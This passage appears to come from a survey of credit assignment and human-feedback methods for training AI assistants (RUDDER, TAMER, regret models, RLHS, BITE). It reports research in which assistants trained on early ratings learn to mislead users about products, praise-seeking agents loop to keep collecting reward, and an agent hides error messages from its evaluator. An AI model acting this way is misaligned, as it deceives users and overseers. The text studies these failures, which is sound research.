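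In longer processes, later events can also blur the effect of early ones. Emadi models this by assuming that a share η, below 1, of the evidence about a step survives each later stage, so η^k remains after k stages. With η = 0.85 and a moderately strong signal, 10,000 final results are enough to judge steps up to about 47 stages before the end, so a 50-stage factory line needs at least one inspection partway through. This range grows only with the logarithm of the number of results, and 100 results would reach back about 18 stages. When every stage blurs the evidence equally, evenly spaced inspections are best.

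If someone uses an assistant for months, this is a reason to ask them for a judgement every few weeks and not only at the end. But the effects of some early choices stay clear. A hotel at the top of a steep street, for example, affects every day of the trip.

### Redistributing the return

Several practical methods try to turn a late score into rewards for single steps. The best known is RUDDER, from Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*. It works as follows:

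1. Collect complete trajectories with their final scores.
2. Train a neural network to predict the final score after every step, from everything that has happened so far.
3. Give each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction.
4. Train the policy on these rewards in place of the late score, and repeat as the policy changes.

Suppose the network makes these predictions for a trip to Lisbon:

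| After | Predicted score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's request | 6.0 | |
| The hilltop hotel | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| The flight with a short connection | 5.7 | −0.1 |
| The two empty days | 6.9 | +1.2 |

The traveller's actual score is 8, but the method can redistribute the predicted score instead. The remaining 1.1, which may be due to good weather, is then not credited to any message. The empty days get the credit and the hotel gets a small penalty, although both belonged to a successful trip.

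Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing a return does not change which policies are best, since each policy still earns the same expected total. They also showed that in a perfect redistribution, each reward equals the change in the true value from one step to the next, and the expected reward still to come is always zero. The learner can then find out how good an action is just by averaging its immediate rewards. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, leaves the late reward in place, so learning can still be very slow. On artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than shaping and several standard methods. It also improved scores on Atari games, especially those with late rewards.

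A network that predicts well can still give credit to the wrong step. If the assistant's last message summarises the whole plan, the network could base its prediction on that summary alone, and the summary would then get all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". Making the network predict after every step helps, because its prediction then has to take the hotel into account when the assistant recommends it.

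Later methods are simpler. These methods are usually called episodic return decomposition, and *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several of them. One uses the least-squares regression from the start of this section. Another divides the score equally, so ten messages on a trip that scored 8 get 0.8 each. Over many trips, a message that appears mostly in good ones still ends up with a higher average. A third fits the score using random parts of each trajectory, as a compromise between the other two.

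### Reasoning backwards from the result

RUDDER asks how much an action changed the forecast. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the result and ask how likely it makes the action. Let π be the probability that the policy takes an action, and let *h* be the probability that it took that action given the final score. The credit for the action is

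(1 − π / h) × score

If the score provides no evidence about whether the assistant took the action, *h* equals π and the credit is zero.

For example, suppose trips score either 8 or 4, each half the time, and the assistant recommends the hilltop hotel on half of all trips. The hotel is part of 40% of the trips that score 8 and 60% of those that score 4. When a trip with the hotel scores 8, the hotel's credit is (1 − 0.5/0.4) × 8 = −2, even though the trip went well. When it scores 4, the credit is (1 − 0.5/0.6) × 4, or about 0.67. Trips with the hotel score 8 only 40% of the time, so its average credit is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0.67 = −0.4. This equals the hotel's advantage, the difference between the average score of trips with it (5.6) and the average of all trips (6). In the long run the formula gives the same result as plain averaging, but it can be much less noisy because actions that made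 no difference get no credit or blame.

The policy's own probabilities are available, but a model has to learn *h* from data. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified learning *h* from limited data as an open problem. The correct *h* also changes as the policy changes.

Another version of the method conditions on a later state instead of the score. This would fail for a chatbot because its later states contain the whole conversation. The state after message ten includes the hotel the assistant recommended in message three, so *h* is 1 for that hotel whether or not the recommendation mattered. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that avoids this problem by conditioning on rewards, then repairs a fault in that work.

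They demonstrate the fault with a task in which only the first of 50 actions matters, like deciding in the morning whether to take an umbrella. Every step except the last brings a random reward, and the last brings a small reward or penalty that depends on the first action. The earlier method applied hindsight to future rewards but not to the reward immediately after an action, so random immediate rewards obscured the learning signal. Applying hindsight to both made learning much faster. In a simpler test with one action and one noisy reward, this change reduced the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. Both comparisons used perfect values of *h*, but the new method also did better when it had to learn them. Ramesh and colleagues found that standard methods are still preferable when useful feedback follows soon after an action.

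### Two methods for conversations

In a conversation, the user's next reply may reveal how the last message went. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use this to divide credit within a customer-service conversation. Their method is Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, or FACA:

1. The agent handles the same request several times, with another language model playing the user.
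2. A program checks the final result of each conversation and gives it 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The simulated user attaches a hidden label to each reply. Confirming, finishing or providing information the agent asked for counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing one's mind counts as −1, and a vague reply as 0.
4. Each label applies to everything the agent did since the user's previous message.
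5. The method standardises both numbers across the conversations, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and adds half the reaction to the outcome.

Suppose two of four conversations succeed and score +1, while the other two fail and score −1. The third message draws a challenge in one of the successful conversations and a confirmation in the other three conversations. The standardised reactions are −1.73 for the challenge and 0.58 for each confirmation. Adding half of the reaction to the outcome score gives the challenged message 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 and the third message of the other successful conversation 1.29. Under outcome supervision alone, both would get 1. The reactions also help when every conversation in a group succeeds or every one fails, because the outcomes are then all the same. This happened in 39% of groups for the smaller of the two models tested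 and 31% for the larger.

Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with otherwise identical training on outcomes alone, using nine sets of customer-service tasks. FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The gains were largest on telecom tasks, which were not part of the reinforcement learning. On one telecom set, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. In these tasks, users change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their replies show whether the agent's advice worked.

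A further test on the smaller model supports this explanation. FACA scored 39.4% and outcome training 34.7%. FACA's score fell to 33.9% when the researchers moved each reaction by one turn, and to 32.7% when they made the reactions random. The benefit therefore depended on matching each reaction to the right message. On a separate test of travel planning, however, the models completed slightly fewer plans with FACA than without it.

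Travel planning shows why a quick reaction can mislead. The Lisbon traveller liked the sound of the hilltop hotel and booked it, which FACA would label +1. She couldn't react to the steep street until she got there. The labels can also count against the agent for things it doesn't control, since a user may have unrelated reasons for changing their mind. Real users don't attach hidden labels to their replies, so a deployed version would have to infer them from the text.

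*MICA* applies a similar idea to emotional support, but measures the user's condition instead of their reaction. A judge model represents a simulated user's condition as a point whose three coordinates measure the unmet needs to be understood, to be comforted and to be encouraged to act. At the origin, all three needs are met. The reward for each reply is the reduction in distance to the origin. If a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reward is 2.

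These rewards resemble potential-based shaping, but they don't cancel out. Without discounting, they add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so a conversation that helps more gets a higher total reward. A reply can also have delayed effects, as when a question lets the user open up two turns later. *MICA* therefore averages two standardised numbers. One is the immediate reward, compared with all the other replies in a group of four conversations. The other is the discounted sum of rewards from that reply onward, compared only with replies at the same turn.

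The main test was EMPA, a benchmark of long supportive conversations. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.7 before training, 28.2 after training on the total for each conversation, and 58.2 after training with *MICA*. The corresponding scores for a 32-billion-parameter model were 68.9, 73.6 and 84.2. All the training used the same distance measurements, so the difference comes from how the methods assigned credit. But the training environment was built on EMPA, and gains on two other tests of emotional intelligence were only about 1 to 4 points. Replacing the judge with either of two other models changed the EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. This suggests that *MICA* doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but no real person took part, and all three models could make the same errors about what comforts people.

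### When nobody knows the rule

Ren and Xie's theory covers scores that aren't sums, but it requires the rule that combines the steps to be known in advance. Nobody knows that rule for human satisfaction, and assuming the wrong one can hide an effect completely. For example, suppose the assistant has booked all four hotel combinations equally often for the traveller who is satisfied only when her two hotels match. In each town, beach and city hotels both have an average satisfaction of 0.5, so the best additive fit predicts 0.5 for every trip. The developer then wrongly concludes that the choice of hotel makes no difference.

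Adding a term for whether the hotels match would solve the problem, but a developer has to think of it first. Ten two-way choices form 45 possible pairs, and larger combinations might matter too. The developer can at least test for a missing term by repeating trips. If travellers who stay in the same two hotels always give the same rating, and the model is always wrong by 0.5, the error can't be due to chance.

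Even when the rule behind travellers' scores is known, the scores may leave out information the developer wants. If travellers follow the peak–end rule exactly, they score a trip as the average of its best day and its last day. A trip with daily enjoyment of 4, 9 and 6 then scores 7.5, and so does one with 8, 9 and 6. No method can recover the 4-point difference in the first day from these scores, even though it matters to a developer who cares how the days felt.

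RUDDER and hindsight credit assignment suit late judgements better because neither needs the score to be a sum. RUDDER's network takes the whole history as input, so it can learn that a beach hotel raises the forecast only if another came before it. Hindsight credit assignment needs only the probability of an action given the score, however the score came about. These methods need a lot of data, which simulators supplied in their tests. One FACA training run produced 154,219 segments of conversation, each with a reaction.

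A trip planner would have far less data. Suppose 100 travellers give their trips an 8, and 40 of them stayed at the hilltop hotel, which the assistant recommends half the time. The standard error on that 40% is about 5 percentage points, so the difference from 50% is only just distinguishable from chance. This example involves only one choice between two hotels. The assistant's messages are free text, so the developer must also decide which of them count as the same recommendation before averaging.

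## What people's judgements of behaviour mean

A traveller who gives a plan an 8, or picks it over another, may be reporting what she has got out of it so far, how she expects it to turn out, or how close it comes to the best plan available. The methods for dividing up a late score all assume that the score measures how well the trip went. A learner that treats one of these meanings as another can learn the wrong behaviour even from honest answers.

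### Praise while the agent acts

The problem is easiest to see when people reward an agent as it acts, much as they would train a dog. Knox and Stone studied this kind of training in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), using TAMER, a system they had introduced in 2009. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). TAMER learns to predict these signals, then takes the action with the highest prediction.

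People take time to react, so TAMER needs a rule for matching a key press to an action. In the grid experiments, the rule was that the press referred to a moment between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Suppose the agent moves every 0.8 seconds and the trainer presses a key 0.3 seconds into a move. The window covers the last 0.1 seconds of the previous move and the first 0.15 seconds of the current one. TAMER therefore gives 40% of the reward to the previous move and 60% to the current one.

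TAMER uses a discount of 0, which means it ignores all reward after the next action. Earlier systems that learned from live human reward also discounted future reward unusually heavily. To test other discounts, Knox and Stone trained new agents on reward models learned from 19 trainers, who had taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a hill. When future rewards counted in full, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. Yet under every model, these agents collected more predicted reward than agents with a discount of 0.

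The cause is that people praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away, and the agent starts five steps from the goal. It can walk straight there, which ends the episode, or step forward and back forever:

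| Discount | Walk to the goal | Step forward and back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 5 | No limit |

Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits". When 42 people trained an agent to cross a small maze, 35 of them gave rewards that contained at least one. Fewer agents reached the goal as the discount factor approached 1.

The researchers then changed the task so that an agent that reached the goal went back to the start and carried on, which meant success no longer cut off the praise. In a new experiment with 107 people, a discount of 0.99 worked about as well as 0, and the agents with the higher discount also learned more about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount of 0.99 found another way, compared with none of those with a discount below 0.9. But agents that planned mainly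 around their current position did much worse, because praise made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones.

Conversations end too. An assistant that gets mostly approving reactions and maximises their total would have a reason to keep the user talking.

### The same step, praised or scolded

People's reactions also depend on what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In its first two runs, the dog crossed the green squares, took a detour round them, or took the shortest permitted route, depending on the group. In the third run, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50.

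The first step of the third run was the same for everyone. People whose dog had been crossing the green squares gave it an average of +9.8, those whose dog had always taken the detour gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had known the shortest route gave it −10.8. The first group saw an improvement on their dog's earlier behaviour, while the other two saw a decline.

TAMER assumes that feedback on an action doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, which instead treats each reaction as an estimate of the action's advantage over what the agent usually does. This would explain why trainers praise less as training goes on, since an action the agent always takes has no advantage over its usual behaviour. A TAMER agent could treat the fading praise as a sign that the action had become worse, and unlearn it. The researchers used COACH to teach a physical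 robot five behaviours, although *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) notes that results may depend on the trainer's skill.

If travellers score trips against what they have come to expect, their average score could stay at 6 for years while the trips improve. A developer who compared one year's average with the next would see no progress.

### Partial return and regret

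Comparisons raise the same question. Christiano and colleagues' evaluators chose between short clips, or *segments*, of an agent's behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two partial returns into the probability of each choice.

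Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a segment starts and ends. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state *s*. If actions have predictable results, a segment's *regret* is

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

This is how much the segment has reduced the best result still possible. The regret model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to regrets, with the sign reversed because less regret is better:

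P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B))

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so V*(start) is −5. Segment A takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. Segment B takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98.

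A third possibility is that people add the reward so far to the future reward they expect. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call this sum the *bootstrapped return*. For someone who expects the agent to head straight for the goal afterwards, it is −5 for A and −9 for B. The difference is again 4, so the prediction is also 0.98.

When people are wrong about the world, a learner can reach different conclusions about what they want depending on whether it assumes they judge behaviour by regret or by the future they expect. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a segment in which it moves left. A learner that knows the real layout and interprets her choice as low regret will conclude that something on the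 left is valuable. A learner that assumes bootstrapped returns estimates her rewards and her expectations separately, so it can attribute the choice to her mistaken expectation. Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works if a reward function can express what she wants and she imagines the future in a consistent way. It also works if she ignores the future, since the learner can set its estimate of her expectations to zero.

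Regret also treats luck differently, since it measures how good a decision was, while partial return measures how things turned out. When outcomes depend on chance, the regret of an action is the value of the best action minus the value of the one taken, whatever happens next. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000, so buying it loses 0.90 on average. Someone who buys a ticket and wins has a partial return of 999 and a regret of 0.90.

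### What people chose in a delivery game

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Coins and roadblocks changed the total by $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

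The average penalty per choice, which is lower when a model fits better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice people made, so regret fits best but leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more.

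With plenty of data, the regret and partial return models both led to near-perfect driving, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model, and without those pairs it produced policies worse than driving at random.

Knox and colleagues also asked whether each model is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited comparisons generated by the model are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Segments containing only best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show the best actions in every state.

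Partial return can fail in three ways:

- **Choices without noise.** Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and the alternative is a safe 0. A person who compares results prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.
- **Episodes of different lengths.** Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. It does turn a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1 per step, so the agent learns to avoid the goal.
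- **Single-step segments.** The discount has no effect on a one-step sum, so these comparisons can't reveal how much later rewards should count. Developers of chatbots usually collect comparisons of this kind, with a whole reply as the step.

Identifiability is a property of the model, and people's judgements may not follow the model. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best actions. The researchers deliberately made this hard in the delivery game, and regret still fitted better. But recognising the best reply in a conversation about a divorce may be even harder. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes a model between the two, which requires people to know less about how the environment works.

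### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

If people choose by regret, most existing systems have misinterpreted their choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes the consequences. A learner that assumes people choose by partial return fits a number to each step so that the sums explain their choices. If people instead choose by regret, that number is the step's advantage, measured against the best possible policy. The system then treats these advantages as rewards and maximises their sum.

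Using exact advantages as rewards does no harm. Shaping with the ideal potential produces the same rewards, which are 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others, so only the best actions achieve the highest possible total.

A learned advantage is only approximate, and comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine its zero point. If the learned scores of the best actions are +0.1 instead of 0, an agent that maximizes their sum can walk in circles and collect 0.1 per step forever, as in Knox and Stone's maze. If the scores are −0.1, every step lowers the total, so the agent ends the episode even when it should continue.

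Knox and colleagues compared this mistake with the correct way to use an advantage, which is to take the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total score predicted which method would do better. Adding comparisons that include steps after the end of an episode, each worth 0, moved the learned scores closer to the right zero point but didn't fully correct them.

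This may explain why RLHF works as well as it does. The standard procedure scores one reply at a time and ignores later turns, which is correct if the score is an advantage. Adding up the same scores over a long conversation could bring back the bias towards or against ending it.

The mistake can be much worse if the learner attaches the score to the situation an action leads to. Suppose a traveller would rather spend a morning in the queue for the castle than at her hotel, because the queue leads to the castle. A learner that ignores her expectations will conclude that she likes queues. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse a case of this type in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose a step in the queue is worth −1, a step in the castle is worth 100, and each visit is followed by about 100 ordinary steps worth 0. Going to the castle whenever possible earns about 1 per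 step. If the learned reward gives the queue only 5 for leading to the castle, staying in the queue forever appears to earn 5 per step, so the agent never leaves and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens in their example when people compare single steps with the future in mind and the learner assumes partial return. The learned reward for each state is then its value plus a constant. They expect the same failure wherever the best experiences are rare and an agent can stay indefinitely in a situation that is useful but unpleasant.

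### Training people to fit the model

If people don't judge as the learner assumes, a developer can change the learner or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge in the delivery game. One experiment showed participants each segment's partial return or regret while they chose (about 40 people per group). Another taught participants to calculate one of these quantities (10 per group). A third changed only the question (nine per group). The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage judging by partial return, or which "reflects better decision-making", to encourage judging by regret.

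Displaying the numbers and teaching the calculation both clearly shifted people's choices towards the intended model. Changing the question had a small effect, which was statistically significant only for partial return. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to random places, a question meant to draw attention to expected results shifted people significantly towards regret instead.

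Training carried over to a new game with a spaceship when people had learned partial return, but not when they had learned regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people. Untrained participants in the new game already fit the regret model more closely than trained participants fit partial return.

In most cases, the shift in people's choices also helped the learner find a better reward function. The exception was the group that learned to calculate partial return and then judged the same game, whose choices fitted the partial-return model better than untrained people's did but produced a worse reward function. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems.

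Such training may improve the measurement, or it may just impose the designer's assumption. In the delivery game it can count as an improvement, because the researchers had told everyone what each event was worth and could check the learned reward against those amounts. Nobody can make that check for a holiday, and although evaluators trained to judge plans by "good decision-making" would agree more closely with a regret model, they would do so because of the training. A better test would be to build one assistant from the judgements of trained evaluators and another from those of untrained evaluators, then ask travellers who had no training how their trips went.

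People may also have no fixed preference to measure. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat feedback as a measurement that depends on the person's knowledge and tiredness, the interface and the state of the agent. They note that subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences might have no true reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people change their judgements when they believe their answers will train an AI system, and they compare collecting preferences to designing a survey. On that view, no question is neutral, and when a developer asks "Which do you prefer?", each person has to decide what the question means.

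### Judging a finished trip

The people who trained dogs and compared vans judged a few seconds of behaviour while they could see the goal. We can therefore learn little from the size of the effects in these small grid tasks about how someone would judge a month in retrospect. TAMER's solution to reaction delay doesn't help, because the timing of a score that arrives a month later doesn't indicate which message it refers to. The arithmetic of the preference models still applies, and for finished episodes it removes much of the disagreement.

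After an episode ends there is no further reward, so V*(end) is 0. If two episodes also have the same start and chance played no part, the difference in their regrets equals the difference in their returns, and the partial-return and regret models make identical predictions. For example, suppose the two agents that started five steps from the goal both finish by the quickest route, so that A takes five steps and B takes nine. Their returns are −5 and −9, and A clearly did better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* simulates human preferences over whole trajectories for this reason. A late judgement also covers the whole trajectory, so it avoids the ambiguity of judging a segment partway through.

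Travellers rarely have the same start, however. Suppose a woman whose father has a bad knee gets her best possible week, which is worth 7. Another traveller gets a week worth 8 but could have had a 10. The second trip has the higher return but a regret of 2, while the first has no regret. A score for satisfaction with the trip would rank the second higher, but a score for satisfaction with the assistant might rank the first higher. Few travellers know what their best possible week would have been, so they may compare the trip with an earlier one, as the dog trainers compared runs with earlier runs.

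The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. After an airport strike, a traveller may rate the trip 3 while thinking the advice was sound. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of preference, because preferences about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and preferences about decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A developer could ask separately how the trip went and whether the advice was good given what the assistant knew. The first answer gives a value for the result, and the second helps to separate the assistant's contribution from the effect of the strike.

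When someone uses an assistant for years, V*(end) doesn't fall to zero. A user who rates the assistant every three months may include in her rating the help she expects over the next three months, then rate that help again once she has received it. Adding up her ratings would then count some of the help twice.

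## Judging before and after the consequences are known

The Lisbon traveller might have given her plan a 9 on the evening she booked, but a month later she gave it an 8. The 9 is a *foresight judgement*, which a person makes before the consequences are known, based on a prediction of them. The 8 is a *hindsight judgement*, which a person makes after seeing the consequences, real or simulated. Foresight judgements give a developer quicker feedback, but training on them may teach the assistant to widen this one-point gap, because the assistant wrote the messages on which she based her prediction.

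### How early ratings can reward false optimism

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this argument for assistants that give advice. It has four premises:

1. The value of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it.
2. Someone who rates the advice before then has to predict what will happen.
3. The advice itself influences that prediction.
4. Training makes whatever raises the ratings more likely.

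Training on early ratings can favour advice that makes people expect too much. Suppose travellers who read an honest description of a hilltop hotel expect a trip worth 6, while those who read one that omits the steep street up to it expect an 8. The trip averages 5.8 either way. An assistant trained on early ratings learns to omit the street, even though nobody asked it to mislead anyone and every traveller rated it sincerely.

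The first premise doesn't hold for every request. Someone who asks for a funny poem can judge it as soon as they read it. The third premise is weak when the user can check the advice, for example on a map that shows how steep the streets are. Early ratings also rise when the plan itself improves, so false optimism isn't inevitable. It is most likely when an assistant can improve its description of the plan more easily than the plan itself.

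### Simulating the consequences

The obvious remedy is to wait for the consequences, but that is slow, and exposing people to bad advice in order to collect their complaints is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead, in a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS:

1. The assistant talks to a user, who may also be simulated.
2. The user decides what to do, such as which television to buy.
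3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts events, works out what happens next.
4. An evaluator sees both the conversation and the simulated outcome, then gives feedback.
5. The assistant trains on that feedback in the usual way.

The user's *utility* is the discounted sum of rewards from the moment the conversation ends. The *foresight value* is the average utility according to the user's own beliefs at that moment, and the *AI-expected hindsight value* is the average according to the world model's beliefs. If the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the assistant's claims can't change the predicted result of a given purchase, though the conversation can still affect what the user buys.

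In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't specify the resolution. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a television without 8K has a utility of −1. Buying a suitable television has a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If B lacks 8K, buying C gives 1 and buying A gives 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

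An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought B. An assistant trained with RLHS recommended C. Suppose the customer fully believes the first assistant's claim, while the world model gives B a 20% chance of having 8K. The foresight value of buying B is 1, but its hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

The researchers built shops, restaurants and online courses along these lines, each with three options, a price and eight features per option. The assistant could see all the facts and the user had to ask for them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the evaluator and the world model, so no human judgements went into the training. In the shopping task, one small model had these results, on scales from −1 to 1:

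| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced almost perfect satisfaction and purchases that were worse than buying nothing.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to test two assistants, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with RLHS. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked the assistant about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, and the regret rate was the share who returned it.

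| Measure | Immediate feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against relying on early ratings. People rated the two assistants almost identically before the outcome, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave much better advice.

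The study only approximated a real purchase. The assistants' replies were written in advance, and participants chose from a short menu of questions. The researchers set the requirement, and nobody had to use the television they bought. "Hindsight" meant reading whether the item met that requirement, and people who bought nothing received no new information. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, so about a hundred people per assistant reacted to the same few sets of replies.

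A separate check supports the use of a simulated evaluator, at least for shopping. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. However, agreement on factual questions, such as whether a dishwasher has adjustable racks, isn't evidence that a model can predict how someone will feel about a week with her father.

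### Asking people again after two days

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) uses a browser extension called BITE to collect evidence from ordinary life. The extension detects chatbot conversations on nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework, and asks the user to rate them. It then checks the user's Gmail for a message, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When it finds one, it shows the user the original conversation and asks for a second rating.

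Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received a follow-up rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The ratings changed as follows:

| Rating | Raised | Lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
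| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Every measure moved against the chatbots, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only just. If nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose. A test that treated those changes as independent would give a p-value far below the reported 0.068, so the researchers presumably compared averages for each participant, which leaves at most eight data points.

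The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently emailing colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that turned out to be confusing and made less food than expected. (That conversation was not among those rated through BITE.) A third read several papers after discussing a school project and then raised the conversation's ratings for relevance and accuracy. These people had learned something they couldn't have known when they first answered.

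The repeated surveys may also explain some of the lower ratings. One participant said the surveys had made them more aware of how readily chatbots agree with people. An email is weak evidence that anyone acted on the advice. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations and travel only 5.8%, and two days is too short to judge travel advice if the holiday hasn't started.

More than 60% of the conversations in BITE never received a second rating. If a booking confirmation email triggers the follow-up question, someone who disliked a travel plan and booked nothing won't be asked. Neither will someone who used a chatbot on their phone. Averaging the ratings received could then make the advice look better than it was, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

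Some tasks avoid the problem because their outcomes can be checked without asking anyone. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, tested agents on replayed news and market data. When an agent warned that a price was about to move, the price showed within hours whether the warning was right. A holiday produces no such record of how much the traveller enjoyed it.

### When the evaluator never sees what happened

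Waiting helps only if the consequences eventually become visible. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of an agent's behaviour and have to guess the rest.

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a computer and then tries to install CUDA, a program that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points, and failing to install it subtracts 5. The agent can add a short command that hides any error message. The user dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than a visible one, here by 1 point.

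The evaluator sees only a log. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent never tried to install CUDA, for a return of 1, or it tried, failed and hid the error, for a return of −5. An evaluator who thinks a hidden error is 10% likely would value this log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

| Result | True return | Return inferred from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
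| CUDA fails and the error is visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the error is hidden | −5 | 0.4 |

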